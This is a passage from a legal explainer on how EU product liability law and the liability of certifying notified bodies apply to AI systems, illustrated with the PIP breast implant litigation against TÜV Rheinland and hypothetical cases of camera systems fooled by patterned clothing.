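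Disclosure can include the test records behind the certificate. Suppose they show that patterned clothing defeated the camera in 15 of 500 trials, and that a manager accepted the result because it met the company's own limit of 5 per cent. Those records would help the worker, even though the product passed. Avoiding tests would be a poor strategy for the manufacturer, because the Directive does not require proof of fault, and without test records the manufacturer would have little evidence to rebut a presumption.

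Courts are likely to presume a defect, a causal link or both in many AI cases. They must do so if the claimant shows that these are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, even after disclosure. The recitals list machine learning as a source of such difficulty and add that a claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. A recent report on tests of the same version against adaptive attacks would help it do so. A RoMA certificate would help little in a case about a deliberate change to the input, because it measures robustness to random changes.

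How much a court can demand will vary by country. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft law lets courts order a defendant to compile existing information into new documents. Finland's draft limits such orders to how existing evidence is presented and does not allow fines to enforce them.

A manufacturer might also argue that nobody could have discovered the weakness when it sold the robot. The Directive allows this defence, but the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the company or its assessor knew. Researchers have published attacks with printed patterns for years, so a certificate issued without considering them would not show that they were undiscoverable. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that have kept the defence in their laws or bills, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft does not provide for it.

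A manufacturer that can still update the software after the sale is also responsible for acting on knowledge gained during that period. Suppose researchers publish a new adversarial pattern in March and an accident happens in September. A certificate from January would not excuse the manufacturer for leaving the weakness open for six months. Its position would be much better if it had supplied an update that the factory never installed.

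The injured worker can claim against the makers of both the robot and the defective AI component, and no contract can limit either maker's liability to him. A buyer that substantially modifies a product and then puts it into service can also count as its manufacturer, so a factory that retrained the camera on its own footage could become liable under the Directive for the part it changed.

Claimants can sue long after the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs has passed. They have three years from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to claim normally ends ten years after the product went on the market. Companies should keep certificates, test records and version histories long enough to cover these periods.

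### What an injured person can claim from the assessor

If the manufacturer is bankrupt, the injured person may seek compensation from the body that certified the product. In the leading European case, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, hid the purchases and falsified invoices. TÜV Rheinland was the notified body that had to assess PIP's quality system.

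Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that TÜV carried out eight assessments between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never physically examined an implant or audited PIP's business records. The first German court dismissed the claim, partly because Schmitt had not shown that her own implants contained industrial silicone. The appeal court held that TÜV owed patients no duty, because the assessment served to help the manufacturer reach the market.

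In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty under the medical devices directive of the time to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that the body's involvement was meant to protect the end users. National law determined whether they could claim damages, but it could not treat such claims less favourably than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible.

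French courts have since reached different results on much the same facts. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV Rheinland in 2021 to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff in a case brought by more than 13,000 women. The court thought TÜV should have noticed that PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* reported that an appeal court in Paris also found TÜV partly liable but rejected many of the claims. TÜV's lawyer objected that this contradicted the European judgment and a decision by the appeal court in Versailles.

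France's highest civil court has tended to side with the patients. The law firm Jones Day (2019) summarises a ruling that TÜV should have investigated further because its subcontractor said it had checked PIP's records of raw materials. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that in January 2024 the court held that the certifier could be liable for not making inspections that might have revealed the defect. TÜV Rheinland maintains in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished products, and that PIP systematically concealed the evidence.

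The same dispute could arise over AI. Suppose a notified body certifies the stadium system after reading a report that puts its overall accuracy under attack at 99 per cent. An annex to the report shows that the system missed all ten banned supporters who wore patterned spectacles. One of them later injures a visitor. The body could hardly say that it had no evidence of a problem. Unlike the old directive, the AI Act also requires the body to run adequate tests itself, as appropriate, if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests. The visitor would still have to prove that a proper assessment would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when the system only searches footage after an incident.

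The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance but doesn't say who may claim against them. National courts will probably start from Schmitt, although the Court of Justice was interpreting a different law whose purpose was to protect patients. The French reasoning also gives assessors an incentive to describe their work narrowly, since a body that claims to have checked a record may be held responsible for what the record showed. This does buyers little harm, because a narrow description makes it easier to see what the assessor didn't check.

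The council has no notified body to sue over the ranking tool. The laboratory that issued the specimen certificate has a contract with the software company, not with the council, and Schmitt does not address voluntary certificates. Whether the council could recover its losses from a careless laboratory would depend on national law, and courts in many legal systems are reluctant to award compensation for purely economic loss outside a contract. The council can improve its position by hiring the laboratory itself, or by getting the laboratory to agree in writing before the purchase that the council may rely on the report.
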